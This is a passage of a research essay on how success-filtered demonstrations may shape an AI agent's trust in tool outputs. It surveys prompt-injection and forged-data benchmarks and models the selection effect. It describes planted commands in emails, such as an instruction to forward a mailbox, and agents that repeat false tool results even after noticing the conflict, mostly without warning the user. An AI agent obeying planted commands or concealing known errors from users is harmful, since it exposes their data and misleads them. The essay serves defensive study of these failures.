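# How selected in-context demonstrations shape an agent's trust in tool outputs

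## Demonstrations, tool outputs and two kinds of trust

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, querying a database or running a program. Before an agent starts a new task, developers often give it demonstrations, which are worked examples of past tasks for the model to imitate. They usually pick examples in which the task came out well. Demonstrations show the model which tool to call and when. They also show it how to treat the text a tool returns, called the tool output, even if the developers didn't intend this. If the agent in every demonstration takes tool output at face value, the model may learn to do the same. This matters because tool output can be wrong, and a stranger may have written part of it.

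### How text reaches the model

The model only produces text. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the developer's program sends the model a request with a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and sends the whole conversation back. The model then calls another tool or writes its final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle using a weather lookup for Paris. The second request contains the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's tool call and the tool output, and the model uses all of these to write its reply.

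The model receives a single long input, the context, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and every tool output so far. Labels identify each piece. In Anthropic's format, for example, a tool output is a labelled block inside a message with the user's role. Companies train models to respect these labels, but a model still has to interpret them, as it does the rest of the context. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) says that current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions from data. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) goes a little too far when it describes an email body, a spreadsheet cell and the user's instruction as arriving in "one undifferentiated token stream" (tokens are the word fragments a model reads), because the labels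 do differentiate them.

Demonstrations go into the same context and work through in-context learning. Aalto University's course page *In-context Learning* explains that the model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters (the numbers set by training), and that the examples affect it only while they remain in the context. A developer can write demonstrations into the system prompt, where Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends wrapping them in tags so that the model can tell them from instructions. A developer can also write them as earlier turns of the conversation, including tool calls that never ran, and the model continues from that history.

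Demonstrations can also come from an agent's memory store, when the agent fetches records of its own past runs on similar tasks. Such a record often arrives through a tool, which makes the demonstration itself a tool output. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, sketches how this can go wrong. An agent guesses from a half-finished thread that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves the guess. Four days later, a new session retrieves it with a record number and a timestamp, which make it look like the result of a lookup.

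Anthropic advises developers to vary their examples so that Claude does not pick up "unintended patterns", and reliance on tool text could well be one of them. OpenAI warns that adding examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### A wrong total and a planted command

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email from a supplier. The agent's mail tool returns the email, which lists three items at £1,200, £900 and £700 but gives the total as £3,800, which is £1,000 too high. A line further down tells the reader to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address.

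If the agent reports that the user owes £3,800, it shows factual reliance, which means treating the content of a tool output as true. If it forwards the mailbox, it grants instruction authority to the email, which means treating a command inside a tool output as one to obey. The forwarding line is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that someone plants in outside content in the hope that an agent will follow it. Shi and colleagues use nearly the same case, in which an agent asked to summarise emails sends private ones to an attacker. "Trust" in both senses is shorthand for behaviour. Bronder points out that the false answers in his own tests are outputs and not direct evidence of what a model believes.

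Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give the distinction a notation. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data (fields that the mail system fills in, such as the sender), $D_U$ the untrusted data (the body, which anyone can write) and $D_A$ the text that an attacker adds to the body. When a planted command works,

$$LLM(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx LLM(I \Vert D_A,\,(D_T,\;D_U)),$$

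so the agent behaves as though the attacker's text had been among its instructions. The attack that Choi and colleagues introduce has a different target:

$$LLM(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx LLM(I,\,(D_T \Vert D_A,\;D_U)).$$

Here the agent continues the user's task but treats the attacker's text as trusted data. For example, the email body might imitate the punctuation that separates messages, so that the model mistakes part of the body for a second email from a colleague.

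An agent built on GPT-5.2 faced both planted commands and forged data in an extended version of *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated office with email, chat, banking and travel tools. The attacks succeeded with 0.2% of 935 planted commands and 49.1% of 108 forged pieces of data. An agent can therefore resist planted commands and still do badly against forged data. I would not read much into the size of the gap, because a forged record is more deceptive than a wrong total and the two sets of attacks differ in other ways besides their use of commands or data.

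Wrong data alone can also mislead an agent. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) altered the results that data-analysis tools returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop, without adding any commands. Across three agent frameworks running a GPT model on 118 tasks, the share of tasks solved fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) planted plausible wrong values in search results. When such a value reached one of the 14 models tested, it appeared in the final answer 68% of the time on average.

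In the reverse failure, an agent adds up the supplier's items, warns the user about the total and forwards the mailbox anyway, since checking the sum doesn't prevent that. The scoring in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) allows for a small version of this, in which a model translating a document that contains a planted question can translate the question faithfully and also answer it.

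It is much less clear whether the two kinds of trust share a cause inside the model. *TrustMI* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a model's internal activity so that it relies less on what users tell it. Applying the method to tool outputs as well lowered the success rate of planted commands in all six models tested. The models still completed about as many ordinary tasks as when the method was applied only to user messages. A general mechanism controlling how much a model relies on a source would explain this result. But the test measured whether models obeyed commands, not whether they believed false facts, so a shared cause remains a guess.

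### When distrust is the mistake

An agent that rejected every tool output would never fall for the supplier's total, but it would be useless. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write and run code while solving mathematics problems. In one case the program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model relied on its own faulty reasoning and answered 18. Errors of this kind made up at least 15% of all errors for each of the four models on each of the four datasets.

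With commands the mistake is subtler, because a sentence that looks like an instruction may be content the user needs. Hermon and colleagues test for this by asking a model to list the universities in a document that contains an inserted question, "What state is Stanford University in?" If the answer contains "California", the model executed the question. If the list includes Stanford, it processed the question as data, and if Stanford is missing, it ignored the question. Security is the share of trials in which the model did not execute the question, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore it. None of the 48 configurations did well on both. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% on fidelity and 47.8% on security. With the SecAlign defence, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

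Guarding an agent can also reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks, so a loss that large is avoidable, at least against the two fixed attacks in that test.

Agents should follow some instructions in tool outputs. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a system that requires its assistant to follow the decision of an authenticated permission checker. The system has delegated authority to that tool, whereas a document merely labelled as an authoritative decision gains no authority by appearing in a tool response. *RAISED* (2026) likewise includes a benchmark whose tasks may contain legitimate instructions from third parties. If the user had asked the agent to do whatever the supplier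 needs for Thursday's delivery, a line asking it to confirm the address would be part of the job, but the line about the mailbox still would not.

Appropriate scepticism means using sound tool outputs, checking doubtful ones and not obeying commands found in data, unless someone entitled to delegate that authority has done so. With the supplier's email, the agent would report the items, add them up, tell the user that they come to £2,800, not £3,800, and leave the mailbox alone.

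Checking helps when an agent has something reliable to check against. In an artificial lookup task, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 an independent checking tool that was always correct. The model called it in all 144 conversations and never adopted a planted false code. When Tao and Yin repeatedly corrupted tool outputs, however, agents checked but still adopted the wrong answer.

A correct answer does not prove that the agent was careful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a correct final answer does not show what evidence supported it. If an agent copies the supplier's total without checking it and the total happens to be right, the run gets full marks and is eligible to be used as a demonstration.

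### What attack success rate can and cannot reveal

The standard measure of instruction authority is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{trials in which the agent does what the planted content wants}}{\text{all trials with planted content}}.$$

*AgentDojo* counts each pairing of a user's task with an injected task as one trial. It reports the results alongside the agent's benign utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody is attacking. The two belong together, for the reasons just given. The measure does not capture the supplier's wrong total.

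A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is bad at following instructions of any kind. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, most of them now several generations old, and found the more capable ones easier to attack. GPT-4 followed planted instructions in 31% of trials, compared with 5% for the much weaker ChatGLM-6B. Poor instruction-following probably explains ChatGLM-6B's low rate, and Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking that for security.

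*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates "principled rejection", where the agent recognises a planted instruction as illegitimate, from "incidental bypass", where the instruction is so far from the task that the agent never engages with it. The distinction is good but hard to apply. The paper's example of principled rejection is an agent that finished its audit without mentioning the instruction, which looks to me as much like incidental bypass.

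### The question

Take one model and one set of tasks, with tool outputs of which some are sound, some are false and some carry commands. Run the model with a set $S$ of demonstrations chosen because their tasks succeeded, with no demonstrations at all, and with an equally large set $A$ chosen by some other rule. Let $R$ be either the rate at which false tool content reaches the final answer or the attack success rate. The question is whether

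$$R(S) > R(\varnothing) \quad \text{or} \quad R(S) > R(A)$$

for either measure. A developer deciding whether to add examples at all needs the comparison with none. But any examples lengthen the context and change its format, so only the comparison with $A$ can pin an effect on the way people chose them. The sound outputs have to be in the test too. Otherwise a set of demonstrations that taught blanket refusal would come out on top.

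No published experiment seems to have varied how demonstrations are chosen and then measured trust in tool outputs. The claim that choosing successful demonstrations raises trust therefore rests on indirect evidence.

Some evidence suggests that context can change how much an agent trusts a source. In one of Bronder's experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 7 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it and in none of 24 when an earlier assistant message did. In another, the user's message announced both sources in advance, and the model adopted the false code in 60 of 60 trials when it came from plain text and in 57 of 60 when it came from a tool result. So the model did not need the tool label to adopt the code, and the surrounding context seems to have mattered a good deal. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) studies a case closer to the question, in which agents use a history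 of past exchanges to decide which fellow agent to rely on. Accuracy drops sharply in nearly all the models when they choose the wrong one. However, the method has the model summarise whom to trust before it answers, a step that ordinary demonstrations lack.

No single kind of remaining evidence settles the matter. Arguments about selection can establish what successful examples leave out, but not whether the omission affects a model. Benchmarks of reliance on tools measure how much a model trusts them before anyone tries to change that trust. Prompt experiments hold the task fixed and vary the wording or presentation, so they can isolate a cause, but usually in a rather artificial setting. Studies of agents that reuse their own past runs are closer to practice, but it is hard to separate the effect of which runs are chosen from the effect of any errors they contain. Work on training models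 to rank sources of instruction is relevant to how firmly a model's defaults hold against examples that conflict with them. Finally, some researchers have tried demonstrations in which the agent encounters hostile content and disregards it. If a few such examples make a model more wary, then examples can affect how much it trusts tool outputs, and it becomes more likely, though not certain, that credulous examples make it less wary.

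## How demonstrations are chosen, and what a success filter leaves out

Writing out agent runs by hand is slow, so developers often have an agent attempt a batch of practice tasks and reuse the runs that went well as demonstrations. A rule that keeps only successful runs is called a success filter. This is a reasonable way to find runs worth copying, but it tends to exclude runs in which a tool returned something wrong, because those runs are less likely to succeed. They are also the runs that could show a model how to handle bad tool output.

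### From finished runs to a prompt

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) described an early automated version, a programming framework that builds prompts. The developer supplies a program, a few training questions and a function, called a metric, that scores the result. DSPy runs the program on the questions, records the input and output of every step, throws away the runs that fail the metric and uses the rest as demonstrations. Developers usually label only the final answers, so nothing grades the steps in between unless the metric does.

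Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Gmail and Amazon, in which an agent runs errands by writing code that calls the apps. Each task comes with unit tests, which check that the agent made the required changes to the apps' data, made no others, and gave the right answer if the task asked for one. An agent built on GPT-4o attempted every practice task. The researchers stored only the runs that passed, and the agent could use these as demonstrations while attempting the tasks still unsolved. After repeated rounds, the store held passing runs for 141 tasks, over 95% of the practice tasks.

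A stored run alternates between the agent's written thoughts, its actions and the tool outputs that come back. To pick runs for a new task, the simplest method is ranking, which scores each stored task description by its similarity to the new one and takes the top few. The top two may demonstrate the same thing, though. Set selection instead chooses the runs jointly, so that between them they cover the steps the new task needs. The chosen runs go into the prompt ahead of the new task. On 168 test tasks the results were:

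| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 21.9 |
| One written by hand | 50.6% | 14.6 |
| One successful run, picked at random | 58.9% | 14.8 |
| One successful run, most similar (cosine ranking) | 64.0% | 13.4 |
| Two successful runs, ranked (BERTScore) | 64.9% | 12.2 |
| Two successful runs, chosen as a set | 65.8% | 11.5 |

Most of the gain comes from having any successful run as a demonstration. Set selection beats ranking by less than a point here, and by 3.6 points on a stricter measure that requires the agent to solve all three variants of a task. The agent also takes fewer steps, which is good if the missing steps were wasted effort but less so if some of them were checks.

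Whole runs are long and expensive to include, so Gupta and colleagues also tried smaller demonstrations. In one version, the agent split the task into subtasks and saw runs of similar subtasks, which was cheaper but solved fewer tasks. In another, they used the agent's latest thought to search the stored runs for similar thoughts, then added the matching step and the next one to the end of the prompt for a single decision. They recommend adding a few of these snippets to the whole runs, although the snippets made no difference with the best pair of whole runs (65.8% either way). Snippets may also encourage misplaced trust, because a two-step excerpt can show an agent using a figure but cut off the check that came three steps later.

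Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, explain why they store only successes. A failed run mixes good and bad decisions, and a model can't safely imitate it until someone works out which are which. Storing successes raised the success rate of a GPT-4o-mini agent from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. But some successful runs caused failures when the agent reused them, because they had succeeded in spite of bad decisions. The remedy was to score each stored run $\tau$ by what happened when the agent retrieved it:

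$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}.$$

The sum covers the tasks for which the agent retrieved $\tau$. The outcome $o_i$ is 1 if task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved $\tau$ during that task. Filtering by this score removes decisions that often do harm, but a habit of accepting tool outputs unchecked would keep a high score as long as the outputs were correct.

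Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, search over whole sets of examples with a method called CASE. It treats each possible set as an arm of a slot machine. Pulling the arm means running the model with that set on 20 validation questions and recording its accuracy. There are far too many sets to try, so CASE predicts the accuracy of a set $a$ with a linear model,

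$$\rho(a) = \alpha^{\top} x_a,$$

where $x_a$ holds each chosen example's average similarity to the validation questions and $\alpha$ holds a learned weight for every example. CASE keeps a list of ten leading sets and five challengers, and picks each trial to reduce its uncertainty about a close contest between a leader and a challenger. On a set of school maths problems it needed 480 model calls where an earlier method needed 3,619, with slightly better accuracy. Purohit and colleagues tested it on maths, table and commonsense questions, not on agents.

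### The argument from selection

The case for thinking that these methods affect trust has four premises:

1. Tools are usually right.
2. Successful runs therefore mostly show an agent accepting a tool output and doing well by it.
3. Those runs fit the rule "always accept tool outputs" and the rule "accept tool outputs that are sound" equally well.
4. When demonstrations fit two rules equally well, the model's prior, meaning the leaning it brings from training, decides between them.

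If all this is right, the demonstrations fail to teach appropriate scepticism, but they don't necessarily make a model more trusting. If they give no evidence about which rule to follow, a model that sees them should trust its tools about as much as a model that sees no demonstrations, so $R(S) \approx R(\varnothing)$ in the notation of the previous section. A difference would appear only in comparison with a set $A$ that includes well-handled tool errors. Concluding that $R(S) > R(\varnothing)$ requires a further claim, for example that the filter favours runs in which the agent skipped its checks, or that models treat steady acceptance as evidence that nothing needs checking.

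The assumption that tools are usually right surely holds better for some tools than for others. A query to a well-kept database will rarely return a wrong answer, whereas a web search returns whatever people have written. There is better evidence that success depends on the source being right. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, compared agents that could reach a source holding the correct answer with agents whose source held a matched wrong one. In one series of tests, scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct source. A success filter will therefore tend to select runs in which the source was right, whether or not the agent was careful.

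### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the mechanism. Suppose a tool errs in 2% of runs and agents either defer to it or check it:

| | Success when the tool is right | Success when the tool is wrong | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defers | 90% | 10% | 88.4% |
| Agent checks | 85% | 80% | 84.9% |

The last column is a weighted average, for instance $0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.884$. Checking costs five points when the tool is right, because it uses up steps and sometimes leads an agent to reject a good answer. It gains 70 points when the tool is wrong, but that seldom happens. So deferring succeeds more often, and a success filter favours it. With an error rate of $e$, the two break even when

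$$0.90 - 0.80e = 0.85 - 0.05e, \qquad e = \frac{0.05}{0.75} \approx 6.7\%.$$

Above that error rate, the filter favours demonstrations that check the tool's output. If checking did not lower the chance of success when the tool was right, the filter would favour it at any error rate above zero.

The tilt toward deferring is small. If half of the original runs defer and half check, $0.884/(0.884+0.849)$, or 51%, of the kept runs defer. Even if an agent reproduced the mix in its demonstrations exactly, and developers rebuilt the pool from its new runs each time, the share would rise slowly, reaching only about 60% after ten rounds.

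The loss of contrast is much larger. Among the kept runs, the share that contains a bad tool output is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.80}{0.884 + 0.849} \approx 1.0\%,$$

so a prompt with eight randomly chosen demonstrations includes one about 8% of the time. More than nine prompts in ten never show a tool being wrong. Oddly, the filter does well with the few bad outputs it has to work with, since eight in nine of the kept runs that contain one show an agent checking.

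Dropping the filter would not help much. A set of eight unfiltered runs would have about a 15% chance of including a bad output, and in half of those cases the agent would be deferring to it. The demonstrations would still lack a comparison between a good decision and a bad one at the same point. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for this comparison, which asks a model to find the earliest decision at which a successful run and a failed run diverged. When only successes are available, a different prompt asks what the successful agents had in common. In this example, the answer would be that their tools were right.

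Measuring usefulness directly, as CASE does, is limited by the same scarcity of bad tool outputs. With a 2% error rate, a set of 20 validation tasks contains none about two-thirds of the time. In those cases, demonstrations that taught careful checking would not score any higher for it, and would probably score lower because of the extra steps.

### Metrics that reward agreement

The metrics discussed so far pass a run if the task actually succeeded. Some also reward agreement with the tool. To stop the model from making things up, Khattab and colleagues offer a sample metric that passes a run only if the answer is correct and also appears word for word in a retrieved passage. Applied to the supplier's email from the previous section, this metric would reject an agent that added up the items and reported £2,800, because that figure isn't in the email. For questions without labelled answers,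 Khattab and colleagues show a filter that requires only a match with a passage, which £3,800 would pass. They use this filter to produce training data for a smaller model, so in that case the habit of trusting the tool's output would go into the model's weights.

Looking at procedure as well as outcome catches more, but not necessarily this. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined the successes of three models on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle airline and retail customers. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of the successes concealed a violation, such as misstating a policy to the customer. An ordinary success filter would keep all of them as demonstrations. One of the checks that Cao and colleagues apply is data faithfulness, which they write as

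$$I_{df}(\tau) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,\forall t:\ \text{data in } A^C_t \subseteq O^{sys}_{\le t}\,\big],$$

meaning that every piece of data the agent tells the user ($A^C_t$) must already have come back from the system ($O^{sys}_{\le t}$). This catches invented prices and confirmation numbers. It also makes tool output the standard of truth. An agent that repeats the supplier's £3,800 passes. On a literal reading the agent that reports £2,800 fails, although a sensible judge would presumably allow the arithmetic.

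Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers may ask another model to judge whether a run succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that confident wording systematically misled such judges, whatever the outcome. An agent that accepts a wrong tool output has no reason to sound unsure, so its run could well pass, while a run in which the agent reports a discrepancy might look less finished.

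If an agent gets the supplier's total right but also obeys a planted command to forward the mailbox, a metric that compares only the final answer would keep the run, and the agent would later see it as an example of good work. Unit tests like AppWorld's, which check for extraneous changes, might catch the forwarding.

### What a model takes from its examples

Whether any of this affects a model depends on how in-context learning works. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns to infer hidden properties of a document during training, because they help it predict the text that follows. Given a prompt full of examples, the model likewise infers a concept that the examples share. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation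 Steering*, turned this account into a predictive formula. For a concept $c$, an alternative $c'$ and examples $x$,

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

Let $c$ be "always accept tool outputs" and $c'$ be "accept tool outputs that are sound". If the examples are equally likely under both, the last term is zero and the prior is unchanged, as in the selection argument. But a single example of an agent rejecting a bad output could change the odds substantially. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of $c$ and the example is 45 times more likely under $c'$, the odds become about 11 to 1 in favour of $c'$.

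The argument depends on the examples being equally likely under both rules, which is true only if a careful agent's checks leave no trace. A careful agent would often make a second tool call or add up the items in its written thoughts, so an example with no visible check is evidence for "always accept". If careful agents leave a visible check half the time, then by the formula each unchecked acceptance doubles the odds on $c$, and eight of them multiply the odds by 256. Demonstrations could therefore make a model more trusting than it would be without them.

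A success filter can also keep many runs that include checks. In the worked example, nearly half of the kept runs come from agents that check tool outputs, so a typical prompt would show several checks even if every output was sound. The demonstrations therefore depend heavily on the agent that produced the runs. If it hardly ever checked, its successes will show unchecked acceptance whatever filter the developer applies.

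Real models probably update less than these sums suggest. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each additional example counts for less than the one before, and their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out data. Their tasks were very different from tool use. Most were yes-or-no questions that could lead a model to adopt a persona, such as a narcissistic one, given up to 128 examples. Behaviour changed slowly at first and then suddenly. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model may settle on a single hypothesis instead of averaging over several, which would also produce sudden shifts. If trust in tools changes in the same way, a few more deferring runs might have no effect, or might cause a sudden shift in a model that was already close to one.

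Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule a model follows when its examples fit two. They gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled texts. In one set, every positive review was about a film and every negative review was about a restaurant, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on items for which the two rules give different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews. The models strongly preferred sentiment, so the prior decided between the rules, as the fourth premise requires.

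Examples that separated the two rules helped less than a Bayesian might expect. Si and colleagues tried to move an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model toward the less natural rule by replacing half of the examples with ones that fit only that rule. Average agreement with the rule rose from 30.5% to 51.6%. Keeping the ambiguous examples and adding a one-line explanation to each raised it to 64.3%. These models are old and the task was simple labelling, but the result suggests that a few demonstrations of rejecting tool outputs may not overcome a strong tendency to accept them.

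A more basic objection is that a model may not learn such rules from its examples at all. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) places the Bayesian account under skill recognition, where examples help a model locate something it already knows how to do rather than learn a new relation between inputs and outputs. Min and others (2022), cited by Si and colleagues, found that models could largely ignore whether the labels in their examples were right. If agents treat demonstrations this way, they may pick up the tools and the format but keep their own attitude toward what the tools return. Si and colleagues also cite later findings that larger models can follow flipped labels, so the objection is probably weaker for larger models.

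There is also some evidence that demonstrations pass on habits nobody chose. Khattab and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve maths problems with a program that asked only for an answer. It scored 24.0% without demonstrations, 44.0% after one round of bootstrapping and 64.7% after two. When they read the prompts, they found that the demonstrations let the model reason inside the answer field. These answers could still pass because only the final number was scored. The habit was useful here, but a habit of accepting tool outputs unchecked would get into the prompt the same way, by appearing in successful runs without being measured by the metric.

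### Where the argument could fail

Successful runs may contain more contrast than the second premise allows. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents sometimes hit a failure, recover and complete the task, and that successful runs can include thorough validation. A success filter keeps such runs, but they are most likely to help with failures that produce an error message, such as a refused login. A wrong total produces no error message, so an agent that misses it won't try to recover.

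The filter may also prevent more harm than it causes. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that leaving failed actions in an agent's context made it do worse at ALFWorld, by more than the added context length explained. Those failures came from the agent's current run, not from demonstrations, but the finding gives developers a reason to be wary of showing a model mistakes.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closer to testing the argument. It used 256 made-up tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. A model wrote a lesson from one past run whose outcome the experimenter had assigned, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool. If lucky successes cause misplaced trust, models should have chosen the worse tool more often after reading a lesson from a lucky success with it. The estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points. Lessons from an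 unlucky failure of the better tool did much more harm. Models that read one chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. A success filter would have removed these lessons from unlucky failures while keeping the lessons from lucky successes, which did little harm.

The result only partly counts against the idea that lucky successes mislead. Nakayashiki tested written lessons rather than demonstrations, and measured which tool a model called rather than whether it believed the output. Every model could also see an accurate record of both tools' reliability, which an agent reading a supplier's email doesn't have.

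The argument would also lose most of its practical importance if models were sceptical of tool outputs from the start and stayed that way, because demonstrations that leave models relying on this prior would then do little harm. It would be wrong if a model given only successful runs adopted bad tool outputs no more often than one given an equal number of runs that included well-handled errors.

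## Benchmarks of how far agents already believe their tools

If demonstrations don't change how much a model trusts tool outputs, its existing level of trust matters. Several benchmarks measure this by giving agents false tool outputs and counting how often the falsehood reaches the final answer. Most models are fairly credulous. The benchmarks test whether agents rely on false information, not whether they obey planted commands, and in most of them the researchers introduced the errors deliberately. Only *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) added demonstrations, and it did not vary how they were chosen.

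### False outputs from three tools

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 14 models and three tools. For web search, agents answered 418 factual questions using real search results in which another model had rewritten the relevant passages to support a false answer. For example, an agent asked who the German chancellor is might read that it is Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

In the summarising task, agents relied on a sub-agent, a separate model that reports on a document. Each report contained one false claim in place of a true one, for example that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. In the arithmetic task, a code executor ran the agent's program and altered every number it printed. A true output $o$ became

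$$o' = s\,o\,\left(1+\tfrac{p}{100}\right)^{d},$$

where $p$ lay between 1 and 100, $d$ was $+1$ or $-1$ (so the number grew or shrank), and $s$ was $+1$ or $-1$ (so half of the outputs had the wrong sign).

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer, usually out of those in which a tool output contained it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts. The averages were:

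| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The averages combine models with very different adoption rates. With the code executor, adoption ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, which solved 93.6% of the problems on its own. With search, every model's adoption rate was at least 41%.

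Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of runs and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The samples are small (the 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate is 14% to 55%), and newer models have since surpassed all four.

### When believing the tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate is not always a fault. Developers give agents tools because the tools can supply what the models lack, and an agent that looks up last week's election result should generally believe what it finds. The override rate leaves out questions the model couldn't answer, but even then deferring can be sensible. Suppose a model solves 93% of arithmetic problems unaided and a code executor is wrong once in a thousand runs. If the two disagree, and their errors are independent, the odds that the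 executor is right are

$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.999}{0.93 \times 0.001} \approx 75 \text{ to } 1.$$

An agent that sides with the executor is making a good bet, and it loses here only because the experimenters broke the executor.

Some errors were much easier to spot than others. Agents adopted 56.3% of altered numbers that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, so they weren't copying blindly. But they also adopted results that were hard to justify trusting. In a harsher version, the executor at least doubled or halved the true number, sometimes changing it a hundredfold, and agents still adopted 24.5% of the results. When search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, adoption was 12.6%.

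Facts that never change also make a fairer test, because outdated knowledge can't justify deferring to the search results. The override rate for these facts was still 53.9%. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results.

The search test was also hard because the altered results kept their original web domains, so the false answer appeared to come from familiar sites, and further searches returned the same answer. A real search would often turn up a page that contradicted it, so the 68% figure probably overstates the harm that a single bad page would do.

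*ToolGate* (2026) studied what appear to be ordinary tool mistakes in agents that answer questions about images. When the agent already had the right answer and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This is far below the override rates above, but the tasks differ, and two rounds of automated labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases about whether the tool was right, wrong or impossible to judge.

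*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents repeatedly misled by a tool can end up worse off than matched agents that receive no evidence from it. Reliable outputs clearly helped the same agents.

Agents were not consistently more careful on longer tasks. Yang and colleagues found an override rate of 21.4% on arithmetic word problems, 47.3% on multi-step search questions, and 91.9% on questions about long documents, which the agent answered from a sub-agent's report. The last figure needs some discounting. The questions had four options, so a model guessing at random would get at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time and seem to know the answer. The agent also could not see the document, so it had little besides the report to go on.

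### Noticing an error and repeating it

Agents often seem to notice that something is wrong. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned false outputs. But the executor applied the same factor each time, so repeating a calculation gave the same wrong number. A program that printed the number 1 would have exposed the fault immediately.

Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning that two Qwen models wrote before their final answers. Qwen3-235B-Think gave the executor's false number in 173 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of them and contained the correct value in 111, but it warned the user in 12. The smaller Qwen3-30B-Think gave the false number in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 and contained the correct value in 259, but it never warned the user. Some of the "conflicts" were remarks about rounding or formatting, so the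 correct values are stronger evidence that the models detected the error.

The two GPT models made such remarks much less often, in 4% to 14% of runs with the executor. OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may contain remarks that the summaries omit. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content from search or the executor included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%.

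Demonstrations would need to teach different things depending on how a model fails. If it misses a wrong total, it needs an example of how to check one. If it works out the right total and then reports the wrong one, it needs an example of what to do after the check, which a run containing only correct tool outputs can't provide.

### The same content from a different source

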